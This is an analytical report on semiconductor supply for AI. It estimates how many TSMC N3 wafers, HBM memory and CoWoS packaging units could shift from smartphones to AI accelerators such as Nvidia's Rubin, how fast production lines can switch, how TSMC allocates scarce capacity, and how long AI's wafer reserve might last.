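Patel estimates that American data centers will add about 20 gigawatts in 2026. Moving 5% of the phone wafers to AI would therefore raise that addition by about 2%, moving 25% would raise it by 10%, and moving all of them would raise it by 40%.

The wafer estimates give similar proportions. If AI uses 58% of about 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026, it already gets 1.1 million of them. Another 109,000 would be 10% more, and all 437,000 would be 40% more. The gain is smaller as a share of everything AI uses, because AI also uses N5 wafers and other countries are building data centers too.

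The reserve is larger if it includes other consumer chips. The upper estimate, which also includes some server processors, is 0.8 million N3 wafers a year. At 55,000 wafers per gigawatt, that would be enough for nearly 15 gigawatts of Rubin systems.

A gigawatt of Rubin GPUs can also do more work than a gigawatt of older ones. Chu and colleagues compare Rubin with the Blackwell GPUs in Nvidia's GB200 systems. In calculations with 4-bit numbers, which many AI models can use, Rubin is 3.5 times as fast and draws 1.6 to 1.8 times as much power, so it does about twice as much work per watt. With 16-bit numbers, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, so it has no advantage per watt. If the other 20 gigawatts were all Blackwell, 2 gigawatts of Rubin would add 10% to 20% to their computing power, depending on the kind of calculation.

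Weak phone sales alone are unlikely to free a quarter of the wafers. In March, Chiam and colleagues noted that phone companies had placed orders expecting sales to grow by a few percent in 2026, while early signs pointed to a fall of just over 10%. Patel expects a much larger fall, from about 1.1 billion phones a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 or 600 million in 2027. But he expects it mainly among cheap and mid-range phones, and most phone processors made on N3 go into expensive ones.

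The decline comes from memory prices, which have roughly tripled. Patel estimates that this adds about $100 to the cost of the 12 gigabytes in an iPhone. Apple can absorb part of that and pass the rest on to customers who pay $1,000 or more. Makers of cheap phones have lower margins, and memory is a larger share of their costs. Patel's analysts in Asia report that Xiaomi and Oppo are cutting their low-end and mid-range volumes by half. Few of those phones would have used N3 wafers.

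In August, Apple still wanted more leading-edge wafers than it could get. The 5% scenario is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many wafers falling demand might free in a year. The 25% scenario would probably require AI companies to take wafers that phone makers still want. Whether they could do so depends on contracts and on which customers TSMC chooses to supply.

### Packaging and memory limited output in 2025

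Every accelerator needs logic, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many can be made. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest US AI chip designers together used very different shares of each input's supply in 2025.

| Input | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Most that output could grow if they took all of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic wafers | about 10% | 10× |
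| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | 1.15× |
| HBM, by value | about 90% | 1.11× |

If AI had taken every leading-edge wafer in 2025, the four designers could have made only about 11% more accelerators before they ran out of HBM. Without more memory, almost all of the tenfold reserve of logic would have gone unused that year. The 11% figure may also be too high. Epoch AI warns that the remaining HBM may not have been spare, because other AI designers may have used some of it, partners may have been holding stock, and the estimates may be off.

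Packaging was the tightest input at the start of 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC expanded that capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a year later, and the designers' share of it fell to between 83% and 86%.

The designers' share of the world's HBM, by contrast, rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. This was partly because each GPU needed more. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM, while the B300, a later Blackwell GPU, has 288. US export restrictions also cut China's purchases starting in December 2024, and by the end of 2025 the American designers were using that freed supply too. Nvidia alone used 69% of the HBM in 2025.

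HBM is also the most expensive part of an accelerator. It accounted for $31.5 billion of the $52.1 billion that the four designers spent on components in 2025, four and a half times what they spent on logic wafers.

### Packaging has eased

By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought the supply of CoWoS packaging was tight but easing, and that logic wafers were now the main limit, with memory next. Packaging can expand more easily than wafer production because TSMC does not have to do all of it. Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 GPUs intended for China, and Google and Amazon have adopted Intel's rival process, EMIB, for some of their chips.

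A rough calculation supports this view for the 25% scenario. Rubin's two logic dies cover about 1,600 mm². Its eight HBM stacks, at the standard footprint of 11 by 11 mm, add nearly 1,000 mm². If chiplets and gaps bring the total to about 3,000 mm², 10 to 15 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer. Packaging 0.7 million GPUs would then take 50,000 to 75,000 wafers, or 5% to 7% of the roughly one million wafers that industry figures imply for 2026. That is less than one month's output at the rate analysts expect for the end of the year.

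A much larger shift could make packaging scarce again. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its CoWoS capacity around the N3 wafers it expects to have for AI, since extra packaging lines would be useless without dies to package. If all the phone wafers moved to AI, the extra accelerators would need 200,000 to 300,000 CoWoS wafers beyond what TSMC had planned.

### The memory for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs

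Nvidia lists 288 gigabytes of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, for each Rubin GPU, so the 0.7 million GPUs in the 25% scenario would need about 202 million gigabytes. That is about 1.6 billion gigabits, the unit the memory industry uses, at eight gigabits to the gigabyte.

Total HBM demand in 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits, judging by a comparison Chiam and colleagues make with other kinds of memory. The extra GPUs would raise that demand by a little under 5%. The 35 billion gigabits is about 9% of all demand for DRAM, the working memory that phones, PCs and servers use and from which HBM is made. Similarly, TrendForce (2026) reports that Joseph Wu of the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya expects HBM to account for nearly 10% of DRAM demand in 2026.

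Memory makers have no spare supply in 2026, so they would have to take the extra 5% from other DRAM. Falling sales of phones and PCs could free some. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a 10% fall in consumer device shipments would free 11.1 billion gigabits, and a 25% fall would free 27.7 billion, nearly 80% of the year's HBM demand.

The 80% figure compares numbers of bits, but Chiam and colleagues estimate that HBM needs about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much with HBM4. The capacity freed by a 25% fall in shipments could therefore supply only about 20% to 26% of 2026's HBM demand. A 10% fall would free enough for 8% to 11%.

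Rubin systems also need ordinary DRAM. Each Vera processor serves two GPUs and has up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power kind of DRAM. That is up to 768 gigabytes per GPU, more than two and a half times its HBM. The table shows both kinds of memory as an equivalent amount of ordinary DRAM, counting each gigabit of HBM4 as three or four gigabits.

| | Billion gigabits of ordinary DRAM |
|---|---|
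| HBM for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs | 4.8–6.5 |
| LPDDR5X for their Vera processors, at the maximum | 4.3 |
| Total needed | 9.1–10.8 |
| Freed by a 10% fall in consumer shipments | 11.1 |
| Freed by a 25% fall | 27.7 |
| Freed by a 50% fall | 55.4 |

A 10% fall in shipments would free just enough DRAM for the 25% logic scenario. A 25% fall would free enough for about 2 million Rubin GPUs. Using all the phone wafers would make 2.8 million GPUs, but shipments would have to fall by at least a third to free enough DRAM for them.

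Several things could change these figures. Some buyers will install less memory with each Vera, and the smallest configuration Chu and colleagues describe has a third less. Chiam and colleagues' numbers imply that consumer devices use about 28% of all DRAM. Patel puts them at more than half of memory demand, which would nearly double the amount freed, although he may be including flash storage. He also notes that cheap phones are losing the most sales. They contain less memory than expensive phones, so phones' DRAM use will fall by a smaller percentage than their unit sales.

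The larger difficulty is that other buyers want the same DRAM. Chiam and colleagues already expect consumer shipments to fall by 10% to 15% in 2026, and they believe memory makers had planned for this. The DRAM freed by a 10% fall therefore probably wouldn't add to the supply that AI companies were counting on. Chiam and colleagues also expect growing server demand to more than offset weaker demand from consumer devices over the next two years. Some of that server demand comes from AI itself, since each Vera has three times as much memory as the processor it replaces.

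### Using less HBM

Patel explains that phone or PC memory would be a poor replacement for HBM in most accelerator uses, even if HBM takes three or four times as much wafer area. An accelerator connects to other chips along the short edges of its dies. One HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, each making about 10 billion transfers a second, for a total of about 2.5 terabytes a second. Ordinary DDR5 memory on the same length of edge would deliver only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second, 20 to 40 times less, so the accelerator would spend most of its time waiting for data.

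Some tasks need less memory bandwidth. When a language model reads a prompt, it processes many words at once, so its speed depends more on computation than on memory. Nvidia designed the Rubin CPX accelerator for this work. Chu and colleagues write that the original design used GDDR7, the memory in gaming graphics cards, and so needed neither HBM nor advanced packaging. Rising prices for ordinary DRAM then removed much of the cost advantage, and Nvidia began exploring versions with HBM. GDDR7 is also a form of DRAM, so accelerators that use it would still compete for memory wafers, though for fewer of them.

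Designers can also give each accelerator less HBM. An HBM stack is made of layers of DRAM, and TrendForce (2026) describes the number of layers as a trade-off between the memory on each GPU and the number of GPUs Nvidia can ship. Nvidia's B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM, a third less than Rubin. At 192 gigabytes each, more than a million GPUs could be supplied with the HBM needed for 0.7 million Rubin GPUs.

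### Why memory makers may not switch

Memory makers can shift capacity between HBM and ordinary DRAM, and until recently they had a strong incentive to favor HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Outlook* (2026) reports that demand from cloud companies since the second half of 2025 has caused HBM to crowd out conventional DRAM and pushed the whole market into shortage. That shortage weakened the incentive to make more HBM.

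The three suppliers set HBM prices once a year, while prices for ordinary DRAM change every quarter. When DRAM prices jumped in the shortage, HBM prices stayed at their contracted level. TrendForce's comparison, which accounts for die size, yield and price, shows DDR5 server memory overtaking HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability in the first quarter of 2026.

A wafer moved from ordinary DRAM to HBM gives the supplier only a third or a quarter as many bits to sell. To earn the same revenue, the supplier has to charge three or four times as much per bit, and more to cover the extra cost of stacking. Patel used a price of about $12 per gigabyte for phone memory, or $1.50 per gigabit, so HBM would have to sell for $4.50 to $6.00 per gigabit. TrendForce's average HBM price for 2026 is $1.74 per gigabit, according to a Korean report on the price negotiations, *삼성전자 HBM, 내년 '1위' 올라서나…10월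 가격 협상도 주도* (권, 2026). Patel's $12 was a round number for one kind of buyer, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but its direction agrees with TrendForce's comparison.

Suppliers appear to have responded. In June, *DRAM price surge tests South Korean memory makers' HBM4 push* (Chiang, 2026) described reports from South Korea that SK Hynix was slowing the conversion of production lines to HBM4 and moving capacity toward ordinary DRAM. A month later, *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* (Li, 2026) presented the rise in DDR5 prices as leverage for the company in negotiating higher HBM4 prices. A supplier can hold out for a higher HBM4 price if it can sell ordinary DRAM profitably instead.

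Wafers that suppliers keep out of HBM may go to server memory rather than back to phones, because the memory that overtook HBM was for servers. Consumer devices can therefore lose supply even while HBM production falls short. The AI industry then gets more memory for its host processors and less for its accelerators.

Higher HBM prices in 2027 should restore some of the incentive. 권 reports that negotiations were due to finish in October 2026 and that TrendForce expects the average HBM price to rise by 121%, to $3.84 per gigabit, with HBM4 alone at $3 to $5. The Tribune's *Samsung's HBM prices tipped to more than double in 2027* (2026) cites local reports that Samsung asked for a price in the mid-to-high $4 range. These figures are forecasts and asking prices. TrendForce also expects contract prices for conventional DRAM to rise by another 10% to 15% in the last quarter of 2026, which would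 raise the price that HBM has to match.

AI companies can probably afford higher memory prices. The HBM in a Rubin GPU costs about $4,000 at $1.74 per gigabit and about $8,800 at $3.84. Patel puts the full cost of a gigawatt of data center capacity at roughly $50 billion, or about $125,000 for each of its 400,000 Nvidia GPUs. The rise in HBM prices would add about 4% to that, or somewhat more if Nvidia also applied its profit margin to the increase. A similar rise in memory prices can wipe out the maker's profit on a cheap phone. The 2026 price contracts may therefore have delayed the shift of memory to AI without stopping it.

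Memory makers can't build DRAM factories quickly, even when prices rise. They built few during several years of low prices, and Patel does not expect significant new capacity until late 2027 or 2028. TrendForce expects suppliers to ship 50% to 60% more HBM in 2027, measured in bits, and still fall short of demand.

The number of accelerators may grow much more slowly than the supply of HBM. Chiam and colleagues attribute most of the growth in HBM shipments to increases in memory per accelerator. They expect Rubin Ultra to have about four times as much HBM as its predecessor, Rubin. If the average accelerator had 50% more HBM in 2027, a 55% increase in supply would be enough for only 3% more accelerators.

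## How quickly can a production line switch, and who decides?

TSMC can make accelerators in place of phone chips within about half a year, as long as the accelerator is already in production on the same node and enough memory and packaging are available. Moving a design to another node takes more than a year. TSMC chooses which customers get the wafers, and early, binding orders seem to count for more than a high last-minute bid.

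### From a freed slot to a finished accelerator

Suppose a phone maker gives up some of its N3 capacity, and TSMC offers it to a company whose accelerator is already in production on N3. The company has a finished design and a proven set of masks, so the factory can switch with the next wafer it starts. It can't convert wafers that are well under way, because they already carry the phone chip's pattern.

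A wafer that starts on 1 January goes through thousands of steps. Patel says an N3 wafer needs about 70 rounds of lithography, 20 of them on EUV machines. If processing takes 13 weeks, in line with Li's figure of more than three months, the factory completes a layer every 1.3 days on average and finishes the wafer in early April. The remaining steps take another ten weeks by Epoch AI's figure, so the first chips ship in mid-June. Chiam and colleagues described a similar timetable for Amazon's Trainium3. They said its first N3 wafers started in early 2026, and they expected a large rise in output in the second half of the year.

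The delay reduces the gain in the first year. If TSMC moved a quarter of the phone wafers to AI from 1 January, only wafers started in the first 29 weeks would become finished accelerators by the end of December. They would yield about 0.4 million Rubin GPUs that year, out of the 0.7 million that the full year's wafers would eventually make. A switch that began in August would add nothing until the following year.

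Packaging could lengthen the wait. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, but in July TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed rival packaging technologies because they would help TSMC sell more wafers. In October its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said demand for CoWoS packaging remained strong and promised enough capacity to meet it, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026).

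Packaging lines freed by making fewer phone chips don't help package AI chips. Kundojjala and colleagues explain that TSMC packages Apple's phone processors with InFO, which stacks memory on top of the processor to keep the phone thin. Nvidia's chips use CoWoS, which TSMC runs in a different facility. Apple and Nvidia may start to compete for packaging later, as Apple's largest Mac chips adopt more advanced stacking.

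Google's experience shows that a company can increase its order for an existing chip within weeks, but may soon reach the limit of what TSMC can supply. Patel's firm saw the capacity reserved for Google's TPUs rise several times within six weeks in the third quarter of 2025, so suddenly that Google had to explain the increase to TSMC. When Google later asked for still more, TSMC replied that it was sold out and could offer perhaps 5% to 10% extra for 2026. Patel pieced this account together from supply-chain data and says he doesn't know exactly what happened.

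### Moving to another node

Adapting an N3 accelerator to use a phone maker's N2 wafers takes much longer. Patel says chip design takes more than a year, so even a company that bid very high for N2 capacity would not get accelerators quickly.

Changing manufacturers takes longer still. Asked about competition from Intel on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said it takes two or three years to learn to use an advanced process fully and design a product for it, then one or two more to raise production. Wei had a commercial reason to stress the difficulty, but Kundojjala and colleagues also think Apple would face two to three years of inferior products if it moved its main processors to Intel or Samsung.

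| Change | What it requires | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Make more of an accelerator already on the node | Free wafer starts, memory and packaging | Half a year to first shipments |
| Move an accelerator to another TSMC node | A new design and new masks, then the step above | More than a year |
| Adopt another manufacturer's process | Two to three years of preparation, then one to two of ramp-up | Three to five years |
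| Build a new factory | Two to three years of construction, then one to two of ramp-up | Three to five years |

Because of these delays, customers now start working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need the wafers. Most designs that will use N2 in 2027 must therefore already exist or be well advanced.

### Which equipment can AI use?

Different designs on the same node can share a factory. TSMC's Fab 18 in Tainan, which makes Apple's N3 processors for iPhones and Macs, had 4 customers in 2020 and 45 in 2025, according to Kundojjala and colleagues. But N3 comes in several versions, and a design made for one is not automatically ready for another. The first version, N3B, had yield problems and cost too much, so most customers waited for N3E, which needs far fewer EUV layers. Google's TPU v7 uses N3E, while Rubin and Trainium3 use a later version, N3P.

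Factories can also share the work on a single wafer. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC is moving some process layers to other factories to free N3 capacity. This probably works because about 50 of the 70 lithography steps on an N3 wafer use pre-EUV machines, which factories built for earlier nodes also have. TSMC describes the arrangement as flexible support among N7, N5 and N3. Chiam and colleagues expected measures like this to raise N3 output above the factories' official capacity in the second half of 2026.

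A larger change is to re-equip N5 lines for N3. Apple's iPhone processors have used N3 since the A17, so they no longer need the N5 lines that made earlier models. Chiam and colleagues identify a lack of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls that hold the machines, as the main obstacle to expansion. Converting existing lines avoids that obstacle. Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* (2026) notes that TSMC normally builds a new factory for each node and keeps the old one running, so conversion is an exception. It also removes N5 capacity that AI chips could use, because Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs are still made on N5.

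The gains from these measures seem substantial. Epoch AI's estimate for the last quarter of 2025 implies about 133,000 TSMC N3 wafers a month, and Wedbush expected 180,000 early in the fourth quarter of 2026. That is a rise of about a third, even though the first of TSMC's new N3 factories was not due to open until 2027. The two estimates use different methods, so the true increase could be smaller or larger.

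N3 revenue grew even faster. N3's share of TSMC's wafer revenue rose from 28% in the last quarter of 2025 to 33% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ* (2026), while total revenue grew by 39%, so N3 revenue rose by roughly 60%. Higher prices probably account for some of the difference between revenue growth and wafer growth.

N2 is much less interchangeable. Patel said in March that N2 was then suitable only for mobile chips and that AI chips would move to it later. One likely reason is that a new process has more defects, which hurt large dies most. AMD's MI400 is an early exception, and Patel considers its use of N2 a big risk that could delay the product.

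As phone makers move to N2, they free N3 wafers that AI companies can use within months, but AI companies can't use the phone makers' new N2 capacity for a year or more. That barrier should weaken as AI designs for N2 and A16 reach production.

### Could older 7 nm lines make AI chips?

Patel's interviewer suggested using 7 nm lines, which are one generation older than N5. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm GPU from 2020, does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, while the newer B100 does a little over 1,000 trillion. Some of that threefold gain comes from better design, which engineers could also use on the older node. The interviewer guessed that a 7 nm wafer might be worth about half as much as a newer one, and that the old lines could add 50 or even 100 gigawatts of AI chips.

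Patel replied that counting operations understates the gap, because a large AI model runs on many chips at once. DeepSeek, for example, spread its model across 160 GPUs to serve users. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of a terabyte a second. An older node fits less computing power on each chip, so the model needs more chips and more of its data must cross the slower links.

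As evidence, Patel compared Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. Blackwell does two or three times as many operations a second, but he says the difference is about twentyfold when both run certain large models at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second.

The comparison between Hopper and Blackwell supports Patel's conclusion less than it first appears to, because both use N5. Much of the difference comes from networking, since Nvidia connected 8 Hopper GPUs at full speed in a server but 72 Blackwell GPUs in a rack. Patel accepts that a new 7 nm accelerator could adopt some of the same improvements. The comparison shows that communication can matter far more than raw operations, but it doesn't measure how much performance an older node would lose.

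Putting more dies in one package would recover some of the loss. Huawei did this with its Ascend accelerators, since it could not make the transistors smaller. Patel replies that designers can do the same on N3, so the newer node keeps its advantage. He does not rule out the 7 nm option if computing power becomes valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

The 7 nm lines could not add AI capacity quickly in any case, because a modern accelerator would need a new design for them, which takes more than a year. TSMC is also already using the equipment. N7 brought in 10% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and some N7 capacity now supports N5 and N3.

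### How TSMC divides scarce wafers

In April, TSMC said it did not "play favorites among our customers". A month earlier, Chiam and colleagues had written that AI customers were getting clear priority over consumer electronics on N3. Both could be partly right, because TSMC can apply the same tests to every customer and still end up favoring AI companies if they are more willing to commit.

Nvidia did well because it committed early. Patel says it offered orders that it could not cancel or return, and may have paid deposits, well before Google and Amazon sought comparable amounts. Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term contracts by March 2026. Delays with some of their own chips also made Google's and Amazon's forecasts less convincing.

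TSMC checks its customers' forecasts against other evidence. Wei told investors in July that he believed each customer was telling the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because ambitious chief executives all expect to grow. TSMC therefore looks at the progress of AI data centers, including buildings and racks, to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Patel says it also asks whether suppliers of memory and circuit boards can support the planned number of accelerators. A customer with money but no memory supply or data center might not get the extra wafers.

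AI chips are also more profitable for TSMC. Patel says the company earns higher margins on high-performance computing than on mobile chips because its lead over competitors is larger there. Chiam and colleagues add that accelerators sell for more because they have larger dies and more complex packaging, and that AI has driven most of TSMC's growth. Phones and PCs offer much less growth because most people who want one already have one.

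However, TSMC does not simply sell to the highest bidder. Wei said in July that he would not suddenly raise prices four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. The company calls its pricing "strategic, not opportunistic". It does raise prices gradually, and Culpium's sources say Wei told Apple in August 2025 to expect its largest increase in years. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* that by October 2026, supply-chain sources thought TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more openly.

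TSMC also likes customers with steady demand. Amazon makes both a server processor, Graviton, and an accelerator, Trainium, on N3. Patel says TSMC is much keener to supply wafers for Graviton than for Trainium, because it expects demand for server processors to grow more slowly but more reliably. He says TSMC also prefers AMD's processors to its GPUs for this reason. Phone chips can benefit too. Kundojjala and colleagues report that TSMC has known Apple's orders three years ahead, and Culpium notes that Apple's products use at least a dozen TSMC factories.

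The preference for stability comes from the risk of building too much, since TSMC would still have to pay for its factories if AI demand collapsed. In January, Wei said he was "very nervous" about investing $52 to 56 billion in a year and that a careless decision would be a disaster for TSMC. Culpium's comparison suggests TSMC is more exposed than Nvidia or Google's parent company, Alphabet. In 2024, depreciation made up 45% of TSMC's cost of revenue, against 10% for Alphabet and under 6% for Nvidia.

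Giving AI a larger share of an existing line is less risky than building a new one, because TSMC can return the line to phone chips if AI demand falls. That works only if phone makers still want the capacity, so TSMC has a reason to keep its consumer customers while shifting wafers toward AI.

### Will Apple lose its place?

Patel expects TSMC to trim Apple's orders but not to drop the company as a customer. Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% more than it needed and cut back during the year. In a shortage, TSMC could supply only what it thinks Apple needs, a little less than Apple requests. Apple would then lose the flexibility to sell more phones than expected. TSMC could also ask Apple to reserve capacity two years ahead and help pay for it, as Patel says AI companies already do.

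Apple would struggle to resist by leaving TSMC. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that redesigning and requalifying its chips for another manufacturer would cost $2 to 5 billion, on top of the years of weaker products. But TSMC also has reasons to keep Apple satisfied. Apple provided about 20% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, and Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that it will take 67% of A14, which TSMC designed for phones as well as data centers. If that forecast is right, Apple's smaller share of N2 and A16 is temporary.

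Evidence from the second half of 2026 is more consistent with TSMC trimming phone makers' capacity than with forcing them out. Apple complained in August that advanced chips were scarce, but this followed a record quarter, and the shortage was easing by November. Market Business News reported that TSMC's smartphone revenue rose in the third quarter, which also supports this reading, though the figure includes other phone makers. On the October call, Wei said he had no intention of leaving business to competitors, according to 聯合新聞網. He also announced another N3 factory in Tainan for the first half of 2028. None of this evidence shows how many wafers Apple requested but did not get.

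### Weak demand, higher bids and government orders

When phone sales are weak, AI chip buyers can get wafers without competing with phone makers for them, although Patel warns that long-term contracts delay the cuts in phone makers' orders. Weak sales may also free little capacity at the leading edge. Wei said in January that makers of high-end phones and PCs were still giving TSMC healthy forecasts for 2026 and 2027.

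AI companies win capacity when TSMC gives them wafers that a phone maker still wants. They may do this by committing earlier or prepaying rather than by offering a higher price per wafer. Chiam and colleagues expect companies that can't get enough N3 wafers to keep existing products on sale for longer or move to N2 sooner. Apple's complaint suggests that at least some of its shortage arose because TSMC gave wafers it wanted to other customers, since a company with weak demand would not be asking for more chips.

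Both of these routes are voluntary for TSMC, but a government could compel a manufacturer to change its priorities. The US Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has renewed many times, lets the president require companies to accept orders for national defense and fill them before other work. Under the Commerce Department's rating system, orders rated DX come first, then those rated DO, then ordinary commercial orders.

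The US government used these powers during the covid pandemic, with effects like those a phone maker might face. In December 2020, Horizon Therapeutics announced a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for thyroid eye disease, because Catalent, the contract manufacturer that filled the vials, had to give production slots to covid vaccines under government orders. Like a chip designer that relies on TSMC, Horizon had no factory of its own for that step, and supplies did not resume until the following spring.

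The American law has limited direct reach over leading-edge chips, because most of the factories that make them are in Taiwan. Kundojjala and colleagues put Arizona's share of TSMC's leading-edge production at less than 5% in January 2026. That share should grow after N3 production starts in Arizona, which TSMC now plans for the third quarter of 2027. The European Chips Act of 2023 also allows priority orders in a declared chip crisis, but TSMC's German factory will make specialty chips on older nodes.

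Governments can also pressure chipmakers without issuing an order. When carmakers ran short of chips in early 2021, the United States, Germany and Japan asked Taiwan for help, and TSMC agreed to give car chips priority. It later said its 2021 output of microcontrollers, the small processors that cars use in large numbers, would be about 60% higher than in 2020. Those chips used older nodes, and the request favored cars over other electronics. In a future shortage, governments might use similar pressure to protect the supply of chips for cars, phones or military equipment from AI demand.

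Even a compulsory government order could move accelerators to the front of the queue but not make the physical process much faster. The government would also have to secure the memory that accelerators need, most of which comes from South Korean companies.

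## How much faster could AI compute grow, and for how long?

The total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If AI's share of leading-edge wafers had not risen in 2025, growth that year would have been closer to 1.8-fold. If the number of AI wafers kept growing at its 2025 rate, AI would use 90% of N3 and N5 capacity around 2028 or 2029. Growth in computing power would then slow to between 1.4- and 1.8-fold a year, unless chips started improving faster than they have recently.

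### How AI wafers doubled in 2025

Epoch AI publishes wafer totals and AI's share of them, but not how much each contributed to the growth in AI's wafer use. Multiplying its figures together gives this breakdown.

| N3 and N5 wafers | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 2.50 million | 3.83 million | 1.53× |
| Share used by the four accelerator designers | 7.1% | about 10% | 1.41× |
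| AI wafers | 0.18 million | 0.38 million | 2.16× |
| Other wafers | 2.32 million | 3.45 million | 1.49× |

AI gained about 206,000 wafers. Output growth alone would have added 95,000, and the rise in AI's share added the other 111,000. On a logarithmic scale, which treats the two factors alike, output growth accounts for 56% of the increase and the higher share for 44%.

This reallocation did not displace other users, who received 1.1 million more wafers than in 2024. AI took only 15% of the added output. Even on N5, where most AI chips were made, other users' wafers rose by at least 29%, regardless of how the other three designers' wafers were divided between the nodes. Still, demand from both accelerators and flagship smartphones kept both nodes in short supply in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research's *TSMC Strengthening Foundry 2.0 Leadership Amid Strong AI and Packaging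 Demand* (2025).

Some of the inputs are imprecise. If AI's true share in 2025 was 9.5% instead of 10%, its wafers grew 2.05-fold, and if it was 10.5%, they grew 2.27-fold. Epoch AI also uses Nvidia's inventory from late January 2026, so its 2025 total may include some wafers from early 2026.

Wafer prices could change the split more. Epoch AI assumes each node's wafer price stays constant, so it counts any price rise as extra wafers. Tom's Hardware's *Why TSMC grew four times faster than its foundry rivals in 2025* lists compounding price increases among the causes of TSMC's growth. If prices for the same wafer rose 5%, total output grew 1.46-fold instead of 1.53-fold. The estimate of AI wafers would barely change, because it is based mainly on the number of chips sold. Expansion and the higher share would then each account for about half of AI's growth.

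TSMC's shipments provide a rough check. In the second quarter of 2025, its revenue was 44% higher than a year earlier, while its wafer shipments across all nodes were up 19%, to 3.72 million, according to The Next Platform's *How Long Before Half Of TSMC's Sales Are Driven By AI?*. Epoch AI's figures imply that N3 and N5 contributed about 330,000 of the roughly 590,000 additional wafers. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out a moderate price effect.

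No likely error would reverse the finding about displacement. Wafer prices would have had to rise by about 40% in a single year for other users to have gained nothing. Including the accelerator designers that Epoch AI does not track would raise AI's 2025 share to at most about 11.5%, which would not reverse the finding either.

### The higher share mattered more in 2026

Total output was already growing more slowly by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that N3 and N5 output was 64% to 69% higher than a year earlier in each of the first three quarters, but only 30% higher in the fourth. For 2026, the estimate of about 4.2 million TSMC wafers implies growth of 22%, not counting N2.

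Accelerators probably used between about 17% and 28% of those wafers, up from 11% of TSMC's output in 2025. The number of wafers used for accelerators would then have grown between 1.8-fold and 3.1-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in share would account for two thirds of that growth at the low end and four fifths at the high end.

Displacement may have begun in 2026. At the low end, other users of N3 and N5 still gained about 400,000 wafers. At the high end, they lost about 40,000, and phone and PC makers lost more than that if AI's host processors and networking chips took a growing share of the rest. But this count leaves out N2, which accounted for about 12% of TSMC's leading-edge revenue by the third quarter and has so far been used mostly for phone chips. N2 wafers could easily have offset a loss of that size.

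### How long the reserve could last

Suppose the number of AI wafers grows by a factor a each year and total output grows by a factor g. AI's share then grows by a ÷ g each year, so a share that starts at s₀ will be s₀ × (a ÷ g)ᵗ after t years. Setting this equal to the largest share AI can reach, and taking logarithms, gives the time until the reserve runs out:

T = ln(maximum share ÷ present share) ÷ (ln a − ln g)

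If AI wafers grow 2.2-fold a year and total output grows 1.5-fold, the rounded rates for 2025, AI's share of output rises from 10% to 90% in T = ln 9 / (ln 2.2 − ln 1.5), or about 5.7 years. The table shows the results for the higher shares of 2026 and for slower growth in total output.

| Present share | What it covers | T if total output grows 1.5× a year | T if it grows 1.2× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
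| 10% | Accelerators, N3 and N5, 2025 | 5.7 years | 3.6 years |
| One third | Accelerators, host processors and networking, N3 and N5, 2026 | 2.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 60% | The same chips, N3 only, 2026 | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |

The reserve runs out sooner if total output grows more slowly, because more of AI's additional wafers then have to come from other users. If AI wafers grew no faster than total output, AI's share would not rise and the reserve would never run out.

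The middle row is the best guide to what remains. By that measure, counting from mid-2026, the reserve would run out in early 2029 if total output grows quickly and in early 2028 if it grows slowly. Using the share for accelerators alone would give later dates, but accelerators can't take 90% of the wafers because they also need host processors and networking chips.

The slow case is closer to what happened in 2026. Growth of 1.5-fold a year for 5.7 years would multiply total output by ten, to nearly 40 million wafers a year. That is very unlikely because factories take so long to build. Reuters reported in May 2026 that TSMC plans to expand N2 and A16 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, but those nodes start from a small base. If they made up a tenth of leading-edge capacity in 2026 and the older nodes stayed level, total leading-edge capacity would grow by only about 9% a year. N3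 is also expanding, so 20% a year is a reasonable guess for total growth and 50% is optimistic.

The 90% maximum is an assumption, and it matters more the closer AI's share is to it. If other users kept 30% of the wafers instead of 10%, T in the fast case would fall from 5.7 to 5.1 years for a starting AI share of 10%, and from 1.1 years to under five months for a starting share of 60%.

The 60% row applies only to N3. When AI fills that node, designers can still use N5 and, with new designs, N2 and A16. AI's N3 wafers also rose at least tenfold in 2026, largely because designers moved their accelerators from N5, but the row treats 2026 as a year of ordinary growth. Even so, the result is close to the forecast by Chiam and colleagues that AI's share of N3 will reach 86% in 2027. A rise from 58% to 86% is about 1.5-fold in a year, the same as 2.2 ÷ 1.5. The match is partly a coincidence, but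 it supports the conclusion that N3's reserve is nearly gone.

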